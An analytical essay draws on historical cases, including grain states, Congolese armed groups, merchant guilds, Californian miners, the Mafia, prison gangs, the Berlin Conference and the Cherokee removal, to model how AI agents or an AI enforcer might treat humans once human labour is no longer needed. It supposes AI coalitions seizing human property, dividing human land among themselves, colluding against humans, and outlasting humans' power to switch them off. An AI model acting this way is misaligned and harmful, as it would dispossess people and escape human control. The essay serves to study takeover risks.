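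Suppose one valley grows grain worth 100, of which a ruler could seize 40, and another grows roots worth 150, of which he could seize 5. If guards for either valley cost 20, he would gain by ruling the first and lose by ruling the second, although the second is richer.

Using several datasets that together cover thousands of years, Mayshar and colleagues found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while having more productive land had no similar effect. They also found that societies living on root crops had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm at all. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls land that is very good for root crops "a curse of plenty", because it prevented states from emerging and held back economic development. But the research measures hierarchy, so it cannot show whether farmers who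 paid taxes lived better than those who had no ruler.

### Why these findings can all be true

The cereals study seems to support the extractive account and the Iraqi study the cooperative one. But the main crop in southern Iraq was barley, which a ruler can store and tax. Barley was the staple across the plain, so it cannot explain why states formed along one stretch of the old river and not another, whereas the need for canals can. Still, a king who organised canals needed income, and he could collect it from farmers in barley. A taxable crop may have made states possible, while a shared problem decided where the first ones formed.

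The Congolese groups already had weapons and followers from the war, so they could go wherever there was money without waiting for anyone to need them. Even so, some ruled by invitation, as the FDLR did in the villages whose chiefs had asked for its help. The same ruler can take power by force in one place and by agreement in another.

The Iraqi lineages are the closest parallel to AI agents dealing with one another. Several agents might depend on a power grid that none of them could run alone, and might accept a common authority over it while still governing themselves. But the Iraqi results suggest they would do this only if leaving was unattractive. An agent that could build its own power supply or move to another data centre might do that instead.

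The difference between coltan and gold suggests what an AI enforcer might tax. Data centres and power stations are like coltan, because they are large and stay where they are. Valuable software is more like gold, because its owner can hide it or send it elsewhere. An enforcer that could not find the software might still tax the electricity and chips that agents need to run it, as the Congolese groups taxed gold miners' spending. This comparison holds only if agents have to buy electricity and chips where the enforcer can see the purchases.

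The Iraqi case is less encouraging for humans than it looks, because the kings needed the lineages to dig canals and collect tribute, and people who disliked the arrangement could leave. If machines did the work and the enforcer controlled all the habitable land, humans would gain no leverage by withholding their labour and would have nowhere else to go. They would be closer to the villagers of Basile, whose foreign ruler, the FDLR, protected them for the revenue. But even the FDLR needed villagers, because it had no other way to feed its fighters in the forest.

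### When protecting people stops paying

The FDLR's choice between taxing and raiding depended on how much it could take at once, how much it could collect each month and how long it expected to stay. A group that collects *T* a month from a village, and has a probability *p* of losing the village each month, can expect to collect *T*/*p* in total. A raid that takes *S* and leaves nothing to tax yields more if *S* is greater than *T*/*p*. With the figures from Basile, raiding yields more if the monthly risk of losing the village is above 27 per cent, ignoring any preference for getting money sooner.

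Villagers could survive a fairly nervous ruler because a raid took so little. The raids usually lasted less than an hour, and the fighters could steal only what they and their captives could carry, worth about $20 per household. Henn and colleagues estimate that an average household's cattle, goats and pigs were worth $921. If raiders could have taken all of these animals as well as they took other goods, they would have needed a much longer future to prefer taxation:

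| Taken at once, per household | Tax per household per year | Time in control before taxing pays better |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $67 | 3.7 months |
| $921 | $67 | about 14 years |
| $921 | $33 | about 28 years |

An AI enforcer would be closer to the lower rows. It might transfer every bank account and land title in a city within a day, and it could keep using the land and power stations afterwards. It would therefore prefer taxing the owners to seizing their property only if it were confident of a long future.

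The last row applies to people who, like the workshop owner undercut by other agents, earned less but still owned valuable land. If the tax from them halved, the enforcer would leave them alone only if it expected to stay in power twice as long. A steady decline in tax has the same effect as a growing risk of losing control. If human output and the tax on it fell by 10 per cent a year, all future tax would be worth only ten times this year's, even to an enforcer certain to rule forever, so it would gain by seizing any property worth more than that.

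People might also lose protection before anyone took their property. When the price of coltan rose, armed groups dismantled the courts and tax offices they ran in villages near the mines. They could collect enough at the mines and apparently no longer thought the villages worth governing. An AI enforcer that got nearly all its revenue from data centres might guard those and leave towns unprotected from robbers.

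## Whom merchants, miners, mafias and prison gangs protected

Medieval merchants, Californian gold miners, Sicilian landowners and American prisoners all relied on private orders for protection when the state was weak, distant or hostile. These orders usually served their members well. Humans might not be members of an order that AI agents created, so how these orders treated outsiders matters more here than how they treated members.

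### Merchants who could leave together

A medieval ruler with enough soldiers to protect foreign merchants also had enough to rob them. He could also save money by doing nothing when his own subjects attacked them. In Boston, England, around 1241, local merchants broke into the lodgings of a group of Flemings, beat them and stole their silver and money.

In 1994 Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that merchant guilds, associations of traders from one town or region, gave rulers a reason to behave better. Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains that a single merchant who refused to come back did little harm to a busy city, because the last few merchants to arrive added little to its trade.

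Suppose *x* merchants bring a city trade worth 200*x* − *x*² a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants, and the hundredth adds only 1. The city collects 10 per cent in tax and spends 5 per cent on protecting merchants, so it keeps 500. It values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. If it fails to protect one merchant for a year, it saves 5, and its losses depend on who stays away afterwards:

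| Who stays away | City saves now | Value of the income it loses later |
|---|---|---|
| That merchant | 5 | 0.45 |
| That merchant and two friends | 5 | 4.05 |
| All 100 merchants | 5 | 4,500 |

A guild could call on all 100 merchants to stay away, but some would be tempted to go back, because a city with few visitors values each one highly and has good reason to treat them well. In this example, 94 merchants could return before the city would gain by cheating one of them. The embargo would then cost the city only about 16, less than the 50 it could save by abandoning ten merchants. Guilds therefore needed a way to stop members from breaking an embargo. A Flemish rule of 1240 barred merchants who defied the guild from selling, lodging or eating with the others.

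In 1280, German merchants and most of the other foreign traders in Bruges moved their business to Aardenburg in protest at their treatment. Bruges made a new agreement with them two years later. It kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored those it had made to the Germans, whose office in Bruges could not punish merchants living in dozens of German towns.

The towns solved this problem by punishing one another. When Bremen refused to join an embargo against Norway in 1284, the others shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. The Germans then beat Bruges on their own in an embargo that lasted from 1307 to 1309. In 1358 their league of towns, the Hansa, threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke a new embargo on Bruges. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break it, but Cologne refused, and Bruges gave in two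 years later.

Humans under an AI enforcer might be in the position of the hundredth merchant. The enforcer might lose almost nothing if one person stopped working, but a lot if everyone did. To use this power, humans would have to stay united while the enforcer offered good terms to anyone who went back to work. They would also need another way to support themselves in the meantime, whereas the merchants could sell their goods elsewhere.

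### What the guilds did to everyone else

The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie thinks guilds existed mainly to enrich their members. Her *Institutions and European Trade* (2011) describes merchant guilds that barred women, Jews, immigrants, peasants and the poor from trade, and bribed officials to enforce the ban. Customers paid higher prices as a result. Ogilvie's chapter on local guilds recounts that in 1330 twelve jurors in Derby complained that the profits of the town's guild went only to its own members.

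*Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (Ogilvie 2020) quantifies this exclusion using a database that covers both craft and merchant guilds. Fewer than 1 per cent of these guilds admitted women as masters. The average fee for becoming a master equalled 276 days of a labourer's wages. In 47 towns, guild masters made up 36 per cent of household heads and 8 per cent of inhabitants. About nine in ten Europeans lived outside towns.

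Guilds could do this because rulers helped them. According to Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds*, guilds gave rulers part of their monopoly profits, and in return the courts punished outsiders who competed with members. In 1742 a German town court jailed a villager's wife for dealing in nails from elsewhere, after the local nailsmith complained. Another court fined three Bohemian villagers in 1662 for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

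She also doubts that merchants needed guilds for their safety. The ruler of Champagne declared in 1148 that attacks on merchants would ruin his fairs, and he and his successors protected all traders with highway police and soldiers. Guilds could also endanger other merchants. In 1162 a thousand members of the Pisan guild in Constantinople attacked three hundred Genoese and started a two-day battle.

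Champagne shows that a ruler who wanted trade might protect merchants even if no guild forced him to. But Bruges also wanted trade, and it still mistreated the one large group that could not sustain an embargo. The guilds probably protected their members from some rulers. Outsiders had no protection from the guilds, and Greif accepts that the Hansa crushed rival groups of traders once it was secure.

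Guilds may even have protected their members partly by shutting other people out. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reworked the 1994 model and found that a guild needed the power to restrict its membership but did not need to punish embargo breakers. If that is right, a guild open to everyone would have been less able to restrain a ruler.

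### Miners who were equally good with a gun

California's gold miners had almost no ruler to deal with. In February 1848 the American military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished Mexican mining law and put nothing in its place. He could hardly have enforced a new law, because soldiers on $7 a month were deserting to dig for gold.

*The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977) uses the mining camps to study how property begins without a government. In 1848 gold-bearing land was so plentiful that a miner who felt crowded could move on, and there was little violence although nearly every miner carried a gun. Tens of thousands of people arrived in 1849, and miners began to hold meetings to divide the land into claims. At Jackass Gulch a claim could be at most 100 feet square, and five jurors settled disputes. A miner lost his claim if there was enough water to work it and he left it for five days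 without a good excuse. If a miner followed such rules, his neighbours helped him drive off intruders.

Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements, and in every case the miners had decided by majority vote. He explained this by assuming that the miners were about equally able to shoot one another. The larger side would then win any fight, so a vote gave the same result without bloodshed. On one stretch of river, newcomers without claims outnumbered the miners who had them. The newcomers voted to cut each claim to forty feet, and the owners had to give way. In 1981 Umbeck extended the argument, proposing that a division of land lasts only if everyone gets at least as much as they could take by force.

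Other researchers think the miners' rights were weaker than Umbeck suggests. In *Property in Land and Other Resources* (Cole and Ostrom, 2012), Karen Clay and Gavin Wright point out that the rules bound newcomers who had never agreed to them. Miners were also free to take over claims that seemed abandoned, which was the most common way to get one. In their earlier *Order Without Law*, Clay and Wright found that the result was constant insecurity and many lawsuits. McDowell (2012) found in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* that miners still mostly obeyed the rules, even when they took one another's claims.

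### Those who could not vote at the miners' meeting

Clay and Wright examined 52 sets of camp rules from 1850 to 1852, and eight restricted foreign miners. The new state government went further in April 1850, when it imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners, nearly three times a soldier's pay. According to Google Arts & Culture, the tax forced many of them out of the mines. The legislature soon repealed it, but brought back a tax of $3 a month in 1852 and later raised it to about $4.

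The National Park Service's *California NHT* says that California's first foreign miners' tax targeted Mexicans and the second targeted Chinese immigrants. By 1870 Chinese miners had paid more than $5 million, a quarter of the state's revenue over the period. The law also barred them from testifying in court, so they had little defence against tax collectors. Hanover College's *Documents on the Foreign Miners Tax* says that collectors often defrauded and abused them.

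The money did give the Chinese some protection. In *Immigration, Exclusion, and Taxation*, Kanazawa (2005) found that some Californians opposed attempts to keep them out in the early 1850s, because the state and local governments were short of money and the Chinese were important taxpayers. As Olson's theory would predict, Kanazawa found that laws to exclude them succeeded only after state finances improved in the late 1850s.

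Native Californians fared far worse, although their dealings with the first miners had been partly commercial. John Sutter, on whose building site the gold was found, agreed to give local people goods worth $200 a year if they left his livestock and crops alone. Traders at first cheated Native miners by using extra-heavy weights to weigh their gold. By the autumn of 1848, according to Umbeck, competition for their labour had raised their pay to about $20 a day, as much as the average white miner earned.

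This did not last. Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016) estimates that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. By his count, reported in Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Native people, many in more than 370 massacres, while Native Californians killed fewer than 1,500 others. Starvation, exposure and disease killed thousands more Native people.

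The state and federal governments did little to interfere with the miners' claims and helped pay for this violence. The miners' meetings gave land to people who could fight for it or outvote others, and nobody there represented the people who already lived on it. AI agents that agreed to respect one another's claims could treat humans the same way, dividing up human land peacefully among themselves without asking the humans.

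### A guarantor who profits from distrust

*The Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta 1993) describes the Mafia as a business that sells protection. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a third man a percentage to guarantee the sale. Many people in nineteenth-century Sicily wanted such a service, because the end of feudalism had put land up for sale and they did not trust the courts and police to protect their property or enforce their bargains.

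Merchants hoped their guild would make trade safer, but a mafioso has less reason to make everyone honest, because people who trust one another don't need him. Gambetta argued that mafiosi therefore maintain some distrust. They also protect only those who pay, which can put others in more danger. Suppose thieves rob each of ten shops once a year. If five of the owners buy protection, the thieves might rob the other five twice a year.

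The Mafia's rules came from its "families", groups of sworn men who usually controlled a territory and could punish disobedience with death. Women could not join. Most customers were not members either, so they had no say over the rules or the price.

It is hard to tell how much the Mafia's customers gain from its protection, because a shopkeeper may be paying mainly to be safe from the Mafia itself. In *The Economics of Extortion*, Luigi Balletta and Andrea Mario Lavezzi used records of payments in Sicily to estimate that the Mafia took up to 40 per cent of small firms' profits, but only about 2 per cent of large firms' profits.

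Some customers paid the Mafia to protect them from poorer people's demands. In *Weak States* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Giuseppe De Feo and Giacomo De Luca studied the peasant leagues that spread across Sicily around the time of a severe drought in 1893. Landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the Mafia to fight the leagues. Poor and badly governed towns might have attracted the Mafia anyway, so the study used differences in rainfall to isolate the Mafia's effects. Where the drought had strengthened the Mafia, fewer people could read in the following decades, public services were worse and elections were less competitive.

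Organised crime also did damage outside Sicily. In the 1970s it spread to Apulia and Basilicata, two regions in southern Italy. In *The Economic Costs of Organised Crime* (2015), Paolo Pinotti compared them with a weighted average of regions that had been similar before then, and estimated that organised crime had reduced their output per person by about 16 per cent.

### Gangs that answer for their members

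Prisoners who trade in drugs cannot ask a court to collect a debt. In *The Social Order of the Underworld*, David Skarbek (2014) argued that California's prisoners once managed with an informal code of conduct, because they were few enough to know one another's reputations. As the prison population grew, they could no longer keep track of everyone, and gangs took over.

A lender now needs to know only which gang a borrower belongs to. If a member fails to pay, his gang has to pay for him, make him work off the debt or punish him. Otherwise the gang could lose credit for all its members or have to fight the lender's gang. Each gang therefore watches its own members and questions new arrivals about their past. This is a version of the group responsibility that Greif found in medieval trade. Medieval merchants often disliked that system because it could punish innocent people. Ogilvie notes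 that in 1191 Scandinavian and German merchants demanded that Russian rulers ban it.

California's prison gangs mostly divide along ethnic lines. A prisoner who doesn't join one usually still has to follow his ethnic group's rules, because others hold that group responsible for him. Prisoners whom no group will accept, such as informers and many sex offenders, risk assault and often ask the prison authorities for protective custody. Humans who wanted to trade with AI agents might likewise need a group of agents to take responsibility for them, and would have no equivalent of protective custody if every group refused.

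Prison gangs can also govern people outside prison. In *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011), Skarbek used court documents to study the Mexican Mafia, which taxes Hispanic drug dealers on the streets of Los Angeles. The dealers pay because they expect to spend time in jail, where the gang could have them attacked. Since the gang earns more when its taxpayers do well, it settles their disputes and protects them from robbery. A street gang that refuses to pay loses this protection and may become a target.

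The Mexican Mafia is similar to Olson's stationary bandit, except that it doesn't need to control the streets to tax people there, because those people expect to end up in jails that it controls.

### Gangs that govern to keep the police away

In Medellín, Colombia, most poor and middle-income neighbourhoods have a gang that sells drugs. Many of these gangs also settle disputes between neighbours, act against thieves and charge local businesses a regular fee. For *Gang Rule* (2024), Christopher Blattman, Gustavo Duncan and colleagues asked leaders from 30 criminal groups why gangs keep order. The leaders said they did it partly for the fees, but also because orderly streets give the police less reason to come and loyal residents are less likely to inform on the gang.

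Blattman and colleagues tested whether gangs ruled only because the state did not. They worked with the city to increase its services in randomly chosen neighbourhoods for two years, but gang rule did not decline. They also studied places where new administrative borders had given some residents better access to city services than others nearby. Over about 30 years, gangs governed more where the state was more active.

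The residents of Medellín therefore benefit from a police force that doesn't fully control their streets. Because they could inform on the gang, the gang has a reason to treat them well. An AI enforcer would have a similar reason to treat humans well if it feared a stronger authority that they could complain to. Without such an authority, it might be less willing to settle their disputes.

### What kept the weaker side safe

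Many of the people who lived under or beside these orders did not belong to them, and their treatment seems to have depended on what they could offer and how much harm they could do:

| Group | What the stronger side gained from them | How they could hurt it | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| German merchants in Bruges after 1307 | Tax and trade | By leaving together | Bruges mostly kept its promises |
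| Traders outside the guilds | Very little | By undercutting its prices | Guilds shut them out |
| Chinese miners | A quarter of state revenue | Hardly at all | The state let them in, then excluded them |
| Native Californians | Labour, then land | By raids | Settlers killed them or took their land |
| Small Sicilian firms | Up to 40 per cent of profits | Hardly at all | They paid heavily for protection |
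| Residents of Medellín | Fees and silence | By informing the police | Gangs kept order for them |

Groups that could make an effective threat did better than groups that only paid. Paying gave people some safety from exclusion or from other robbers, but it did not stop the ruler from overcharging them. The Chinese miners lost even that safety when the state needed their money less. The Mafia's customers could buy protection but could not keep the price down. Outsiders who competed with members or held land that members wanted were in the most danger.

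The state helped the weak only when it had a reason to restrain private enforcers. Police in Medellín have such a reason, and prison officials protect prisoners whom the gangs reject. But German town courts enforced the guilds' monopolies, and California's government spent public money on killing Native people.

The Native Californians do not fit this pattern well. In 1848 they had labour that miners wanted to buy, and they could do enough damage that Sutter paid them to leave his farm alone. Judging by the other cases, both advantages should have protected them. One explanation is that they lost both as settlers arrived. California had about 107,000 people by the end of 1849 and about 264,000 by the end of 1852, so there were plenty of other workers and far more armed men. Their ability to fight back may then have made their position worse, because their raids gave settlers a reason to attack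 them but never did enough damage to make the settlers stop.

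## When strong powers extended law to weaker peoples

California's miners respected one another's claims while settlers drove out the people who already lived there. Governments have made similar bargains by treaty, but some have given legal protection or votes to people they could have kept exploiting. Assadi argues from several colonial cases that the strong rarely take everything, even from people who cannot stop them.

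### The Berlin Conference

From November 1884 to February 1885, representatives of fourteen states met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and new colonial claims in Africa. *Between law and history* (Craven, 2015) describes their main purpose as preventing war between rival colonisers. No African took part, and the organisers left out even Zanzibar, whose sovereignty all the important European states recognised.

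The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* carefully protected the signatories' interests. A state that took new land on the African coast had to notify the others so that they could object. Two states with a serious dispute over the Congo region had to try mediation before going to war. The treaty protected foreigners' property in the region and gave them the right to buy and sell land. Africans received religious freedom, equal treatment on railway tolls and a promise to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", but no equivalent right to keep their land. An American delegate, John Kasson, wanted colonisers to obtain the inhabitants' consent unless the inhabitants had provoked the aggression, but the treaty did not require this.

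The signatories had no shared enforcer. They never set up the commission that was supposed to supervise shipping on the Congo, and Germany violated the Congo's neutrality in 1914. Even so, they divided most of Africa over three decades without fighting one another over it.

Historians doubt that the conference itself divided much of Africa. Its rules on new claims covered only the coasts, which Europeans had mostly taken already. Africans also had some influence on the borders. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2025) found in *Endogenous Colonial Borders* that older political frontiers directly affected 62 per cent of the borders between African countries, partly because Europeans negotiated treaties with African rulers.

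A ruler's signature on a treaty was valuable because a European government could show it to its rivals. But a typical British draft offered protection in return for a promise not to deal with any other foreign power, so a ruler who signed could no longer play one European state against another. King Leopold II of Belgium's agents collected treaties from more than 450 chiefs, and the other powers recognised his claim to the Congo, where his government became notorious for its brutality. Those powers later cited the Berlin treaty when they complained about his treatment of Africans and his restrictions on trade. Belgium took over the colony in 1908, after many of its people had died.

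The *Lagos Observer* wrote that the world had perhaps never seen robbery on such a scale, according to African Arguments' *A robbery on so large a scale* (2024). On Assadi's theory, a robbery like this should alarm anyone who might be next. Latin American diplomats were alarmed, but *Seeing the Berlin Conference from the Periphery* finds that they opposed foreign intervention while accepting the ranking of peoples by "civilisation" that Europeans used to justify it. An AI that feared becoming obsolete might similarly argue that it belonged in the protected group instead of defending the humans outside it.

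### The Cherokees

Assadi accepts that the United States took more from Native Americans than most conquerors take, but he doubts that this served American interests. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native peoples to adopt more productive farming, which would let them live on less land and give up the rest without harm. He thinks this policy worked well for the Cherokees until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, both because of racism and because the government had too few police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse.

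Assadi is right about how much the Cherokees had changed. By the late 1820s they had farms, mills, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned slaves. He is also right that removal could bring heavy losses for the United States. When the Seminoles in Florida resisted removal, the resulting war lasted from 1835 to 1842 and killed about 1,500 American soldiers.

Jackson's policy was less of a break with Jefferson's than Assadi suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia to obtain the Native land there as soon as it could peacefully and on reasonable terms. In a private letter the next year, Jefferson hoped that influential Native leaders would run into debt at government trading posts and sell land to pay. He expected the tribes to eventually become citizens or move west of the Mississippi.

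The Cherokees' best protection was a 1791 treaty in which the United States guaranteed their remaining land. But from 1828 Georgia extended its own laws over them, and it did not let them testify against white people in its courts. Georgia imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living among the Cherokees without a state licence, and he appealed to the Supreme Court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833, and President Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokees.

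Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a removal treaty that the nation's elected government rejected, and the U.S. Senate approved it by one vote more than required. About 7,000 soldiers and militiamen carried out the removal in 1838. Some 16,000 Cherokees had to go west, and perhaps 4,000 died. A government that could find so many men to expel the Cherokees could probably have done more to protect them, so a shortage of police explains little of its failure to do so.

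This case is a problem for Assadi's hope that gradual contact would make humans safer. The Cherokees had traded with Americans for generations, and American law recognised their claim. Assadi could reply that they remained a separate nation, whereas he expects humans and AIs to work in the same companies under the same law. Some Cherokees in North Carolina, who lived outside the nation's territory, managed to stay. A white merchant they had adopted helped by buying land for them in his own name.

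The seizure also did little to make white Georgians fear for their own property, because they were receiving the land and could see from the racial line that they would not be next. Assadi expects a loss of confidence to deter such robberies, but in this case there seems to have been almost none.

### India's princes and the Tasmanians

Assadi also points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. At independence in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two fifths of the country.

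The British had earlier been less restrained. Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and took the rich kingdom of Awadh because he considered it badly governed. In 1857 much of northern India rebelled, but many princes helped the British. The British Crown then promised to respect the princes' rights and largely stopped annexing their states. In Awadh, Dalhousie's successor confiscated nearly all private land in 1858, then returned most of it to landowners who submitted. The British seem to have respected property mainly where they needed the owners' help or feared another revolt.

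Independent India needed the princes less, and within about two years it had absorbed nearly all their states. It let them keep much of their private property and promised them pensions, which it paid until 1971. Assadi could fairly cite this as a government honouring, at least for a generation, the claims of people who were no longer useful to it. But the princes had something to bargain with at the start, since they gave up their states in return for those terms.

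Assadi thinks Tasmania is the clearest case of a strong power gaining from total expropriation. He describes its people as having lost almost all technology and compares them to humans of half a million years ago. He says the British could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and that the survivors of a short war died out for reasons nobody fully understands.

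The settlers did gain valuable grazing land and never had to return it. But the rest of this account is unreliable. The Tasmanians were modern humans whose ancestors had reached the island about 40,000 years earlier. They killed around 200 colonists in the war of the 1820s and early 1830s. In 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts to drive the Tasmanians out, but the men captured only two people.

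Negotiation worked better. At the end of 1831 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded the last groups fighting in those districts to stop. The government sent about 200 Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where most died, many from pneumonia, influenza and other lung diseases. In an 1846 petition to Queen Victoria, survivors wrote that they had not been prisoners but had given up their country by agreement. Thousands of Tasmanians today descend from other Aboriginal people, especially women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

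The Tasmanians negotiated an agreement, but they had no way to enforce it once they had stopped fighting. Assadi, however, uses Tasmania as an example of what can happen when the weaker side cannot negotiate.

### How an elite can gain by obeying the law

Rulers sometimes do agree to live under the same law as everyone else. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, explain how this can make the rulers themselves better off. In their model, an elite and a larger group of ordinary people all choose how much effort to put into things that benefit everyone, such as production or defence. The argument has six steps:

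1. Without a state, someone who shirks loses only the benefits of other people's future cooperation. If those benefits are worth *B* a round, and people value the next round at *δ* times this one, nobody will put in more effort than *δB*.
2. An elite that controls the soldiers can add a punishment worth *g*. Ordinary people will then put in up to *δB* + *g*.
3. The elite exempts itself from this punishment. Its members put in *δB* at most, and enjoy the results of everyone else's work.
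4. Because the elite does so little, *B* is smaller than it could be, which gives ordinary people less reason to cooperate.
5. The elite might gain if all its members worked harder, but each would prefer to leave this to the others. If they accept a punishment worth *ρg*, they will put in up to *δB* + *ρg*. When *ρ* is 0 they are above the law, and when it is 1 they face the same punishment as everyone else.
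6. Their extra effort raises *B*, so ordinary people work harder too, which raises *B* again. The elite gives up its privilege if it gains more from this than the extra effort costs.

Suppose the elite is a quarter of the population, *δ* is 0.8, and one more unit of effort from anyone creates 1.2 units of benefit. If every member of the elite works one unit harder, each person in the society gains 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. Ordinary people respond to each unit of benefit with 0.8 units of extra effort, which creates another 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.72 units, and so on. The elite's total gain is 0.3/(1 − 0.72) = 1.07, slightly more than the 1 unit of effort it costs. The result changes if ordinary people's extra effort is worth less:

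| Benefit from one more unit of ordinary people's effort | Elite's gain from one more unit of its own | Does the elite gain by accepting punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.07 | Yes |
| 1.0, because harsh punishment already makes them work hard | 0.75 | No |
| 0, because machines do the work | 0.30 | No |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore expect more equality when rulers can't punish people as harshly, when the elite is larger, or when extra effort becomes more valuable. Greater wealth alone does not have this effect, because it also makes the elite's privileges more enjoyable.

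Japan is their clearest example of effort becoming more valuable. After American warships forced the country to open to trade in the 1850s, its leaders decided they needed a stronger army and economy. They disarmed the samurai, recruited soldiers from every class, gave farmers legal title to land and later adopted a constitution that protected private property. Commoners had made few demands for these rights and posed no threat of revolution.

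Ancient Sparta shows how narrow such equality can be. Its citizens called one another equals, but they were a small warrior class living off the work of helots, who were slaves or state-owned serfs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think cheap iron weapons helped ordinary Athenians win legal protection. In Sparta the state controlled these weapons, so they helped only the citizens.

*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) similarly argues that elites secure ordinary people's property to encourage investment. It finds that this is harder when people are divided by identity, which would matter if AIs saw humans as a separate group.

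The last row of the table is the most important for humans in an automated economy. AIs would gain nothing by accepting punishment to encourage humans to work, but they might still accept it to encourage one another. If AIs were 90 per cent of the population, their extra effort would bring them 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 even if humans contributed nothing. Humans would benefit too in this model, because everyone shares the results of everyone's effort. But AIs could probably keep most of those results.

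In the model, the enforcer also has no interests of its own, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave open how a society could keep one impartial. The Cherokees won their case under a law that was supposed to bind Georgia too, but they lost their land because the president did not want to enforce it.

### Votes as a promise that outlasts the threat

European elites who extended the vote in the nineteenth century were usually under more pressure than Japan's reformers. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did it to prevent revolution. That motive alone doesn't explain why they gave up power instead of keeping it and simply paying the poor to stay quiet.

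Suppose a revolution would be worth 6 a year to each poor person, and the elite can afford to pay each of them up to 10. The elite will pay only in years when the poor are organised enough to revolt. If they are organised in four years out of five, the payments can average 8 and the poor will accept them. If they are organised in only one year out of five, the payments average at most 2, so the poor do better to revolt while they can. With the vote, they could set taxes in the other years too, and would no longer depend on the elite's promise to pay.

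The model therefore unexpectedly predicts that a constant threat can lead rulers to make payments instead of extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. Germany's rulers introduced a welfare state but kept real power until 1918, while Britain and France extended the vote despite having weaker workers' movements. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition behind this result, so the exact prediction is less certain than the general idea.

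In Britain, riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded a reform that increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The evidence about the 1832 reform is more disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying he wanted to prevent revolution, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues they misread him. Broader studies mostly support their theory that the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights. *Workers of the World, Unite!* examined European countries between 1820 and 1938, measuring the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. It found strong support for the theory, and some evidence that war also led to wider voting rights.

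Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a threat of revolution. When only a few people can vote, politicians can win by giving favours to particular members of the elite. With a larger electorate, they have to offer things that benefit many people, such as public services. Most of the elite may prefer this if they value the services more than their chance of a favour. Przeworski cites their finding that wider voting in England brought no large transfer of wealth to the new voters, which would be surprising if the elite had extended the vote to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson point instead to taxes, which rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927.

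AIs might have a similar reason to give humans a vote if their own leaders were wasting resources on favours. But they could get the same result by giving votes to more AIs.

Governments can take the vote away after granting it, although Acemoglu and Robinson assume they cannot. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. In *Racial Restrictions on Voting*, Dharmapala (2024) studied 131 mostly English-speaking places and found that racial bars on voting became more common after independence gave local settlers control. His main estimate is an increase of about 60 percentage points within ten years, although the effect was smaller among places that changed status during the period he studied.

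Dharmapala thinks distant imperial governments were more willing to include non-Europeans because settlers had less influence over those governments. The US federal government played a similar role after the Civil War and in the 1960s. Humans might do better under an enforcer whose main supporters had no use for human land, although having a distant government was not enough to protect the Aboriginal Tasmanians.

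### What humans would have left to offer

These cases suggest that the strong extend law to the weak because they want their labour, fear what they might do, need them as allies or care about them.

If AIs did all the work, the first reason would disappear. Japan's leaders gave commoners rights because they needed soldiers and productive farmers, and AIs would need neither from humans. Owning property would be a poor substitute for being needed, since the Cherokees owned land their neighbours wanted, which put them in more danger.

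Humans' ability to threaten AIs is probably greatest now, while companies can still switch them off. If that power is going to fade, Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that humans should use it now to gain lasting control instead of payments, which might stop once AIs had nothing to fear. Voting rights would be of limited use if AIs could later revoke them. Building protection for humans into a joint enforcer's goal might last longer, if humans did it while they could still refuse to let AIs create one. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

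Humans could also be useful allies if AIs were divided. Suppose two coalitions of AIs control 49 and 48 per cent of all military resources and humans control the other 3 per cent. Human support would give either coalition a majority, so both would have reason to offer humans good terms. Indian princes received such terms after helping the British in 1857. But if the coalitions settled their differences first, as the colonial powers did at Berlin, they could divide the human share between them. Humans would also lose their bargaining power if they promised one coalition never to deal with the other, as many African rulers did.

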